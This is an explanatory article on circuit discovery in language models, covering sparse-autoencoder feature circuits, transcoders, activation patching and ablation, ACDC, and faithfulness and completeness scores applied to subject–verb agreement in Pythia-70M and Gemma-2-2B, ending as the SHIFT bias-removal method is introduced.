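# Sparse feature circuits and transcoder circuits as tests of circuit discovery in neural networks

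## What a circuit is and how one is scored

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim accounts for one behaviour, such as a language model's choice between "is" and "are" after a given subject. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network turns its input into its output. Early circuits in language models were built from large components, which often play several unrelated roles. Two papers from 2024 proposed finer parts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues) builds circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a short list of active features, many of which match a concept a person can name. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate one layer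 of the model while most of their own units stay inactive. Researchers have since compared newer methods of circuit discovery against both kinds of circuit.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for coming next. At each position in the text the model holds a vector, and every layer changes that vector in two steps. A set of attention heads brings in information from earlier positions. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Dunefsky and colleagues, slightly simplified:

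x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each component adds its output to the token's vector rather than overwriting it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and say that components "read from" and "write to" it. A head in the ninth layer can directly use what a head in the second layer wrote.

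This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that could use its output. Researchers can draw a finer graph by splitting a head into its separate inputs, giving every token position its own copy of each node, or using single neurons as nodes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

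The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, is still among the best-studied. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that the second clause has not used. It prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues attributed this to 26 attention heads, or 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. A few make the wrong name more likely. A circuit whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers is called a component-level circuit.

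### Patching and ablation

Researchers find out which nodes matter by changing them and observing the output. The standard procedure is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with an example about landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and store its activations, the numbers that its components produce. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one point in the model, such as the output of one MLP layer, they replace the activation with the stored one. They measure how far this moves the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat the test at every other point of interest. A large shift indicates that the point carries information about the landmark.

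The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. If the stored activations come from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching finds components that track the language of the prompt and misses those that recall the fact. It cannot detect a component that does the same thing on both prompts, however important that component is to the answer.

Marks and colleagues write the quantity that patching measures as an indirect effect:

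IE(m; a) = m(x_clean, with a set to a_patch) − m(x_clean)

Here a is the node, a_patch is the value it takes on the other input, and m is a number computed from the output. In the example from "Sparse Feature Circuits", the clean input is "The teacher", the other input is "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If a node encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, setting it to its plural value will raise m.

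Patching from a second prompt is one form of ablation, which means replacing a node's activation to see what the model does without it. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on a node's average output as if it were a constant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on how language models compensate for damaged parts, notes that zeroing a component also typically puts the network in a state unlike those it normally enters, unless training included some random dropping of layers.

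Mean ablation replaces a node's value with its average over a set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this deletes only part of the information in the node. It deletes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so it can remove the names from a sentence without removing the grammar. In the sentences about Mary and John, a name always occurs twice. An average over those sentences would have preserved that fact, which the model needs for the task, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

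Counterfactual ablation, also known as resample ablation, inserts the value that the node takes on another input, such as the same sentence with a plural subject. Every inserted value is therefore one the model produces on a real input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this method, and cite an earlier argument that zeros and averages both push the model too far from activations that could actually occur. Averaging the effects of counterfactual ablation over many inputs can give a different result from mean ablation, which inserts a single average activation, because the network is nonlinear. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching is sensitive to details of method, and recommends corrupted prompts that look like ordinary ones.

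Ablating nodes one at a time can miss redundant components, whatever replacement value is used. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, ablating one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test finds that neither matters. Wang and colleagues saw redundancy in a real model. When they ablated all the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the gap in logits between the two names shrank by only 5%, because heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name.

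### Searching for a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. Conmy and colleagues automated that search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts with the complete graph and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing what flows along the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how much further the model's predictions move from those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the increase in divergence is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

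ACDC was tested on a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. The circuit is the part of GPT-2 small that continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the graph's 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit found by hand. The ACDC paper reports that the method tends to miss components that work against the right answer, and that in one case the order in which it visited the edges changed the result. ACDC is also slow because it tests each edge separately on the model, so later methods mostly estimate all the effects together from gradients.

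### Neurons, features and the networks that find them

A list of heads and layers leaves much unexplained. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, although the model could not do the task at all when they removed all the MLPs after the first. Treating an MLP layer as one node shows only that the layer does something useful.

The obvious smaller unit is the neuron. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a shorter vector. The entries after the nonlinear function are the MLP activations, one per neuron, and the vector the layer adds to the residual stream is the MLP output. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" more loosely, also applying it to single coordinates of MLP outputs and other internal vectors.

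Neurons have a poor reputation as parts of a circuit because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active for two different concepts, the reader cannot tell from its presence in a circuit which one the model is using. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest models of superposition, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some directions must overlap, and measurements of one feature pick up traces of others. These traces do little harm as long as few features are active together. For example,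 suppose two features are never negative and share a single dimension, with one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative one. When only one is active, the sign shows which. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that a network could keep all its features at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons, because the feature directions do not line up with the neuron axes. Whether neurons make poor circuits is also now disputed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports neuron circuits about as small as those built from features.

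A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the features from the activations alone. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce a model's activation vector x while keeping few hidden units active. Marks and colleagues write the result as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) says how strongly feature i is active on this input (for most features the value is zero), b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total activity of the features. Their SAEs had 64 times as many features as x had dimensions, and the error still made up 1–15% of the variance. They keep the error in the circuit as a node of its own, an error node, which nobody can interpret but which at least stops the missing part from vanishing unnoticed.

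A transcoder has almost the same form and a different target. Where an SAE takes in an activation and tries to return that same activation, a transcoder takes in what enters an MLP layer and tries to return what the layer puts out. Dunefsky and colleagues define it by

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

with a training loss of ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, z holds the activations of the features, and λ sets the price of having many of them active. Each feature thus has one vector that determines when it switches on and another that it adds to the output. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small responded most strongly to the tokens "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and evidently stands for Polish and similar surnames. An SAE describes the state of the model at one point; a transcoder stands in for a piece of its computation, and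 the later cross-layer transcoder extends this to several MLP layers at once. Either can yield features that are easy to describe and that the model makes no use of, a gap that Shi and colleagues stress, so a circuit of features needs causal tests as much as a circuit of heads does.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The usual test of a finished circuit is to keep it and ablate everything else. Let m(M) be the average result of the full model M on some measure, m(C) the result when only the circuit C keeps its normal values, and m(∅) the result when every node is ablated. Marks and colleagues define

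faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

and take for m the difference in log-probability between two candidate answers, which equals the difference between their logits. Subtracting m(∅) removes whatever the model achieves with general information about the task and none about the particular sentence. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model, and 0 that it does no better than the fully ablated network.

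Completeness is the same ratio for the circuit's complement, that is, for the model with the circuit ablated and the rest intact:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A lower completeness score is better, despite the name. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it, so the ideal score is 0.

In an invented example, the correct verb's logit exceeds the incorrect verb's by an average of 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 in the fully ablated model, so the range to be explained is 3.5. The circuit alone reaches 3.3, so it recovers (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.8 of that range, which is its faithfulness. The complement reaches 0.85, so (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1 of the range remains when the circuit is removed, which is its completeness.

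Faithfulness and completeness need not add up to 1, and both are needed because a model can contain redundant subcircuits. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical subcircuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one will measure a faithfulness of 1 and may think the search is finished. But the complement contains the other subcircuit, so completeness is also 1, which is the worst possible score unless the complement outperforms the model.

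Neither score is confined to the range from 0 to 1. Some heads push the output towards the wrong answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can do better than the whole model. At 4.7 logits, the invented circuit would score 1.2. The scores also depend on the kind of ablation. Under counterfactual ablation, ablating every node is the same as running the model on the other input, where the opposite verb is more likely, so m(∅) might be −4.0 instead of 0.5. A circuit that still reached 3.3 would then score 0.91. Researchers disagree about how far such choices undermine the measure.

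Circuits must also be judged by size, because the entire model, counted as a circuit, scores perfectly on both measures. Researchers therefore plot the scores against the number of nodes to see how small a circuit can be before its scores drop. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reduces such a curve to a single number by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the graph to all of it, and computing the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1.

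Older papers define faithfulness and completeness differently. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap in performance between the model and the circuit, so smaller was better. For their circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, compared with the model's score of 3.56. Their completeness test was much harder because the model and circuit had to perform similarly after any set of the circuit's nodes was removed from both. There are too many sets to try them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. The completeness ratio that Marks and colleagues use tests only the removal of the entire circuit, so a good score is weaker evidence than the name might suggest.

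### In what sense the two approaches are benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues designed *MIB* as a benchmark. They fixed its tasks and counterfactual inputs in advance, withheld a private test set and opened public leaderboards. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Dunefsky and colleagues set out to publish a benchmark, but their sparse feature circuits and transcoder circuits became informal references as later researchers borrowed from them.

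Some papers borrowed the tasks as well as the scores. To check that their method worked, Marks and colleagues had adapted four kinds of sentence from an earlier study of subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues call the result a "standard benchmark" and score circuits on it with the same two ratios, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. However, they ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, while the original paper used Pythia-70M, which is roughly a hundred times smaller. The papers share a procedure but apply it to different models, so a faithfulness of 0.9 in one cannot be compared directly with 0.8 in the other.

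A published circuit can also serve as a result to reproduce. Dunefsky and colleagues revisited the circuit for the "1517 to 15" task to see what transcoders would add to an analysis made with heads and neurons. Researchers have since tried to reproduce transcoder circuits too. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to study how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with plain neurons and report analogous steps. There is no agreed score for such comparisons, so researchers have to judge whether two diagrams, often of different models, show the same mechanism.

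Finally, the methods themselves serve as baselines. Arora and colleagues compare their neuron circuits with SAE circuits across circuit sizes. *RelP* (2025) keeps the sparse features and changes only how it estimates which of them matter, comparing its estimate with the one Marks and colleagues used. A better result in these comparisons means that a method finds a smaller or more faithful circuit, or the same circuit with less compute, but not that the circuit is the right one.

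To judge whether a method has found the right circuit, one would need to know the right circuit. Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC against circuits that people had found by hand, but they warn that those circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones. When a method's result differs from a published circuit, either could be wrong.

The correct circuit is known only for networks built to contain it. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from explicit programs. It recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, the replacement that most researchers trust least, but did poorly with values from corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to solve the Mary-and-John task through a circuit they had specified, then scored each method's ranking of the edges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what chance should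 give. The best gradient estimate scored 0.81. Exact patching of one edge at a time, which such estimates are meant to approximate, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching, which is slow, on too few examples. They add that testing edges one at a time can mispredict the effect of removing many at once.

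## How a sparse feature circuit is computed

Marks and colleagues start with a language model, a set of SAEs trained on its internal vectors, a collection of inputs, and a number m computed from the model's output. From these they build a graph whose nodes are SAE features and error terms. Most of the effort goes into estimating how much each candidate node changes m, because there are too many nodes to test one by one.

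### Putting the features inside the model

To use SAE features as nodes, Marks and colleagues first make them part of the model's computation. Wherever the model produces a vector x for which they have an SAE, they replace x with its SAE decomposition, including the error term. The decomposition sums to exactly x, so the model's predictions don't change. But each feature activation fᵢ(x) and the error are now separate variables. Researchers can set any of these variables to another value and run the rest of the model, or compute how strongly m responds to it.

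Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for the six-layer Pythia-70M: one for the token embeddings and, in every layer, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they used SAEs from a public collection, three for each of its 26 layers. A node is one feature at one token position. Each SAE also contributes one error node per position, which is much coarser than a feature because it is a whole vector with as many dimensions as x.

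The substitution needs some care when it comes to gradients. The natural way to compute the error is by subtraction, as x minus the SAE's reconstruction. If a feature's activation then rises slightly, the reconstruction rises with it, the error falls by the same amount, and x does not move at all. The software would report that no feature has any effect on anything. Marks and colleagues avoid this by making the software treat the error as a constant when it computes the gradients of features. That in turn blocks gradients on their way back to earlier layers, so they copy the gradient at the rebuilt x straight to the original x. After both repairs the gradient for feature i is what one would hope for, the gradient of m with respect to x, measured along the feature's direction:

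∂m/∂fᵢ = ∇ₓm · vᵢ

### Choosing pairs of inputs and a measure

For subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues use pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the difference in log-probability between the two verb forms as m. The choice of pairs determines much of what the circuit can contain, because patching cannot detect a feature that is equally active on both inputs. For example, the model might need a feature that signals the end of a noun phrase, where a verb may follow, to produce any verb at all, but if that feature were equally active on both inputs, it would be missing from the circuit. The circuit therefore explains only how the model chooses between "is" and "are" when it is about to produce a verb.

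### Estimating the effect of every node

Computing exact indirect effects takes one run of the model per node. Marks and colleagues report the average number of features active per token for each of their Pythia SAEs, and these averages add up to almost 1,900. Features that are inactive on both inputs can be skipped, but a single pair of six-word sentences would still require roughly 10,000 runs.

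Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that replaces all these runs with a linear approximation. It is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats m as a straight line whose slope is the gradient at the clean input:

IE_atp(m; a) = ∇ₐm (at a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The estimate is the gradient of m with respect to the node, multiplied by the change in the node's value between the two inputs. Running the model once on each input gives both values for every node, and one backward pass from m gives all the gradients, so the method needs three passes however many nodes there are.

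The estimate is good as long as m really is close to a straight line between the two values. Where it bends, one can measure the slope at several points along the way and take the average. This is the method of integrated gradients, which *Interpretability*, a post defending the method, traces back to a 2004 paper in economics. Researchers first used it on neural networks to attribute an output to parts of the input, and only later on internal features. The version that Marks and colleagues use is

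IE_ig(m; a) = (1/N) · [Σ_α ∇ₐm (at a = α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch)] · (a_patch − a_clean)

with N = 10 and α taking the values 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. The first of the ten points is therefore the fully patched value, and the last lies nine tenths of the way back to the clean one. The factor 1/N turns the sum of the slopes into their average. In the 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues printed the formula without it, which would make every estimate ten times as large. The version published in 2025 has the factor.

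For a node that moves alone, the average slope over the whole path, multiplied by the distance, is exactly the change in m, so more steps bring the estimate closer to the true indirect effect. In practice nodes rarely move alone, because the features of an SAE do not depend on one another and can share the same ten runs. Nodes in later layers depend on earlier ones and need their own runs, so the extra compute grows with the number of steps times the depth of the model. When features share runs, they all move towards their patched values together. The slope for one feature then partly reflects the movement of the others, and the result can differ from the exact effect of patching that feature alone.

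The two estimates can differ by a factor of ten, as in this invented example. Suppose a feature for plural subjects has the value 0 on "The teacher" and 1.6 on "The teachers". A later unit that reads this feature switches on only when the feature exceeds 0.8. The gradient of m with respect to the feature is 0.05 below that level and 0.95 above it. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at the clean input, "The teacher", and estimates the effect as 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08. Integrated gradients samples ten points, five of them above 0.8, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which is the true effect. If the researcher keeps only nodes with an estimated effect above 0.1, attribution patching leaves this feature out of the circuit.

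Attribution patching can also overestimate the size of an effect. If "The teachers" is the clean input, it starts from the steep end of the curve and estimates an effect of −1.52, when the true effect is −0.8.

To see how often this happens in a real model, Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects for nodes on 30 sentences in which a relative clause separates subject and verb. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error nodes, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the layer-0 MLP (layers count from 0) and in the early residual stream. The invented case suggests this would happen if m is flat near the clean value and steeper further on. A likely reason is that an early node affects the output through all the later layers, each of which can add nonlinearity. Integrated gradients were considerably more accurate for these nodes, so Marks and colleagues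 used them in their experiments despite the extra computation.

Better estimates of influence seem to give better circuits, at least for larger components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied integrated gradients to the edges between components and found more faithful circuits than plain attribution patching did on many tasks. Circuits chosen by exact activation patching were sometimes more faithful than either. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient at this step with a different estimate of a node's influence.

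### Averaging and cutting

Each node now has one estimate for every pair of inputs. Marks and colleagues average these over the dataset and keep a node if the absolute value of its average exceeds a threshold T_N. Because they use the absolute value, the circuit keeps nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb as well as those that help, whereas ACDC tends to drop the former. But because they average before taking the absolute value, a feature that raises m in half of the sentences and lowers it equally in the other half scores near zero and is
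 dropped.

How to treat token positions depends on the data. The agreement sentences follow a template, so the subject and the last word before the verb are always in the same positions. Marks and colleagues therefore count the same feature at two positions as two nodes, each with its own average. The circuit can then show that a feature matters at the subject but has no role at the end of the clause. Ordinary text has no template, so the fourth word of one passage doesn't correspond to the fourth word of another. For ordinary text, they sum a feature's effects over all positions in each text and then average over texts. The feature appears once in the circuit, without information about where it acted. Effects of opposite sign can cancel here too, so a feature that contributes 0.3 at one position and −0.3 at another receives a total of zero.

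### Estimating the edges

A list of important nodes does not show which nodes feed into which. An edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d should measure how much u influences the output by acting directly on d. But u usually also influences d through other nodes in the graph. Those indirect routes have their own edges, so including them in the edge from u to d would count the same influence more than once.

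Marks and colleagues therefore define the weight of an edge by an intervention. Let K be the set of nodes that lie between u and d. Patch u, hold every node in K at its clean value, and note the value that d takes:

d′ = d(x_clean, with u set to u_patch and every k in K set to k_clean)

Then run the model on the clean input with d set to d′ and everything before it unchanged. The resulting change in m is the weight of the edge. As with nodes, doing this exactly for every pair of nodes would take far too long, so they estimate it with gradients:

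IE(m; u→d) ≈ ∇_d m · ∇_u d (with K held fixed) · (u_patch − u_clean)

The formula multiplies three terms. From right to left, they are the change in u, how strongly d responds directly to u, and how strongly the output responds to d. To hold K fixed, the software treats each intermediate node as a constant when it computes the middle term.

In another invented example, u is a plural-noun feature that rises by 2.0 when the subject becomes plural, and d is a feature that promotes plural verbs. Each unit of u directly raises d by 0.3, and each unit of d raises m by 0.5, so the edge from u to d has a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.3. A feature k between them adds an indirect path. Each unit of u raises k by 0.4, and each unit of k raises d by 0.5, so this path raises d by another 0.2 per unit of u. An ordinary gradient would combine both paths, giving a total response of 0.5 per unit of u and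 an edge weight of 0.5. With k held fixed, the edge weight stays at 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 appears on the edge from k to d.

In the preprint, Marks and colleagues separated these routes by subtraction for edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers. They computed the full gradient of d with respect to u, then subtracted the product of the gradients along the route through each intermediate node. In the example, this gives the same answer, 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The published version uses the single formula above for all edges.

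If d is an error node, it is a vector, so the middle term is a matrix with one row for each dimension of d. Computing that matrix directly would need a separate backward pass for every row. Marks and colleagues avoid this by first computing ∇_d m, then taking its dot product with d while holding ∇_d m constant. The gradient of that dot product with respect to u is the product of ∇_d m and the matrix, so two backward passes are enough.

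A separate threshold, T_E, then determines which edges are kept. In most of the published circuits, it is about a tenth of the node threshold. The edge estimates are probably rougher than the node estimates, because the printed formula evaluates both gradients at the clean input. It therefore has the same weakness as attribution patching and does not use the ten intermediate points.

### When there is only one input

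Many behaviours do not come in neat pairs. There is no obvious counterpart to a professional biography that a classifier has to sort by occupation, or to a passage from the web in which the model correctly predicts the next word. For such data Marks and colleagues compare each node with zero:

IE(m; a) = m(x, with a set to 0) − m(x)

Both estimates also work for zero ablation, where a_patch = 0. Attribution patching becomes −a · ∇ₐm, and integrated gradients average the slope at ten points between zero and the node's actual value. A commenter on *Attribution Patching* points out that an estimate of zero ablation should include the minus sign, and the reply treats the sign as a convention in which positive means important. Marks and colleagues define m as −log P(y), where y is the correct answer. If removing a feature makes the correct answer less likely, m rises, so the useful feature gets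 a positive score even with the minus sign.

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it puts the model in an unnatural state. This is less of a concern for SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs, than for error nodes, which are zero only when the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly.

The zero baseline also counts in full any feature that would have cancelled out between two similar sentences, so the circuit includes everything the answer depends on, both general grammar and the detail that decides it. Sentence pairs, where they exist, are better for isolating one distinction.

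### Where the method breaks down

The share of activation variance left in the error nodes is a poor guide to how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. The share is largest for the SAE on the attention output of layer 4 in Pythia-70M, at 17%, slightly above the 1–15% range that Marks and colleagues give in their text. Yet when they replaced that output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.01. The residual-stream SAE of layer 3 leaves out just 4% of the variance, but replacing the residual stream there with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.58. A rise of that size means the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, a little over half of its former probability.

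When an error node has a large effect, the circuit shows that something important happens at that point in the model, but not what. Marks and colleagues can only guess at the role of such nodes from their position in the graph. They noticed that better SAEs generally left a smaller share of the total effect in the errors, and suggest that circuits could therefore be used to test SAE quality. Some features in Gemma-2-2B are hardly more informative than errors. They are active mainly on the token that marks the start of every text. They can have large effects on the output, but nobody could say what they represent, and Marks and colleagues left them out when labelling features.

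Marks and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand for the circuits they drew, so that a person could label every node and still see each type of feature. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, a node threshold of 0.1 left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuit in the diagram recovers about a fifth of the model's performance. In the preprint, the same threshold gave 69 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.19. A lower threshold admits more nodes and generally raises faithfulness, but makes the graph harder to read.

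A threshold chosen for one circuit does not carry over to another, because it is a cut-off in units of m. A value that removes minor features where effects are small may remove hardly any where effects are large, so two circuits cut at the same threshold are not necessarily comparable. For the agreement circuits in Gemma-2-2B, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.073 to 0.5.

The weight of an edge from u to d depends on the dataset. Attention heads and MLP layers lie between u and d, and their response to a change in u depends on the rest of the text. The gradient ∇_u d captures that response for one input, and the edge weight is an average over the inputs in the dataset. A strong edge between two features in the agreement circuit is therefore evidence of how they interact on the sentences in that dataset. The same features may have a weak connection or none on other text. Transcoders, by contrast,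 make it possible to calculate part of the connection between two features from the learned weights alone, without an input.

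## What sparse feature circuits have been tested on

Marks and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of problem. They measured how well the circuits account for subject–verb agreement, used a circuit to remove a gender bias from a classifier, and applied the method to thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found in a large text corpus. The first results, from 2024, cover only Pythia-70M, a very small model even then. The version published in 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B for the first two problems.

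### Subject–verb agreement

An English verb has to agree with its subject, which is harder when other words separate them. The test uses four kinds of sentence. In each example below, the model has to continue with the first of the two verb forms.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
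| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

In the last two kinds, another noun is closer to the verb than the subject is. A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would be wrong whenever that noun and the subject differed in number.

Marks and colleagues found each circuit on one part of the data and scored it on another, using mean ablation with a separate average for each position in the sentence. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on neurons, which they defined broadly as single coordinates of internal vectors. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, averaged over the four kinds of sentence, while it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 feature nodes and 50,000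 neurons, which widened the gap from roughly fifteenfold to a hundredfold. The size of the gap depends on what counts as a neuron. Arora and colleagues reran the suite in 2026 with a different kind of neuron and got far smaller neuron circuits.

The node counts are also slightly biased in favor of features, because a whole error vector counts as one node and neuron circuits have no equivalent. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes on the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those on the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach, however many features it had.

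This fits how much Pythia-70M's prediction loss rises when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector. The rise is at most 0.05 for an attention output and 0.15 for an MLP output, but 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream. Everything that one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream, so an error there is much harder to bypass. The good scores for small circuits therefore depend partly on nodes that nobody can interpret.

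The scores also leave out the first third of the network, so in Pythia-70M they start at layer 2. Features in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. A circuit found on sentences about teachers might have an early feature for "teacher" and none for "secretary", and would then fail on the test sentences even if everything after the first two layers were right. Starting at layer 2 is a reasonable way to avoid this problem, but it means that the score would not drop if the circuit were wrong in the early layers, where the model begins to determine whether the subject is singular or plural.

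The contrast between features and neurons was even sharper for completeness. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating only a few feature nodes, even with all the error nodes left running. Doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. So the error nodes, though necessary for good performance, are not enough without the features. The result is weaker evidence that the circuits leave nothing out, because if the model's computation passes through a bottleneck, ablating it destroys performance whether or not the circuit contains anything else important.

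Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could understand the parts, by asking annotators to rate the interpretability of features and neurons in Pythia-70M from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features 52.8. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, while the corresponding neurons averaged 30.2. The annotators were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from a Slack channel, so other people might give different ratings. It also matters for a grammar task that they often labelled features by topic, such as text about politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

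### The circuit for agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues labelled every feature in the 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", and described two pathways through it. Both start with features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. In the first pathway, these features directly promote matching verb forms wherever in the sentence a verb might come. The second pathway carries the subject's number past the relative clause. Features just after the subject detect that the clause has begun, and others detect where it ends. At the clause's last word, attention brings in the subject's number so that the next verb can match it.

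The corresponding circuit in Gemma-2-2B has 223 nodes and the same two pathways. It also includes a kind of feature not reported in Pythia, which tracks whether the head noun of a phrase is singular or plural and stays active on every word until the phrase ends. These features promote the matching verb form throughout the phrase, most strongly at the last word.

Circuits for similar kinds of sentence also share many features. In Pythia-70M, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with the one for relative clauses, and many of the shared features detect the start of both constructions. There is less overlap with the circuits for simple sentences and for agreement inside a clause, where nothing separates the subject from the verb. The earlier study from which Marks and colleagues adapted the sentences had found the same grouping. This consistency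 is some further evidence for the circuits, because faithfulness and completeness don't test how circuits for different kinds of sentence relate to each other.

The labelled circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21 in both models. This seems surprising for Pythia-70M, whose circuit has 86 nodes, because 100 nodes recovered most of the performance in the earlier result. One possible reason is that the earlier result is an average over four kinds of sentence, and agreement across a clause may need more nodes than the other kinds. Another is that the 86 nodes include some from the embeddings and first layers, which the score excludes.

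The evidence that feature circuits can be faithful comes from different graphs than the evidence that they are understandable. The graphs that scored well are larger, and nobody has labelled them in full. The graph that people have read recovers about a fifth of the performance, and even it is not fully readable because it contains error nodes.

Faithfulness does not add up node by node, so the score does not imply that the two pathways are four-fifths wrong. A chain of features can score close to 0 only because a few of them are missing. The small circuit could contain all the main steps and lack only supporting features, or it could miss a third pathway made up of many features whose individual effects fall below the threshold. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to label the additional nodes, or use the two pathways to predict how the model will behave on a new kind of sentence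 and then test the prediction.

### Removing a gender bias from a classifier

In the second test, Marks and colleagues check whether a circuit is useful, using a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They compute a circuit that explains a classifier's correct answers, inspect each feature, and ablate those that should be irrelevant to the task. They can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

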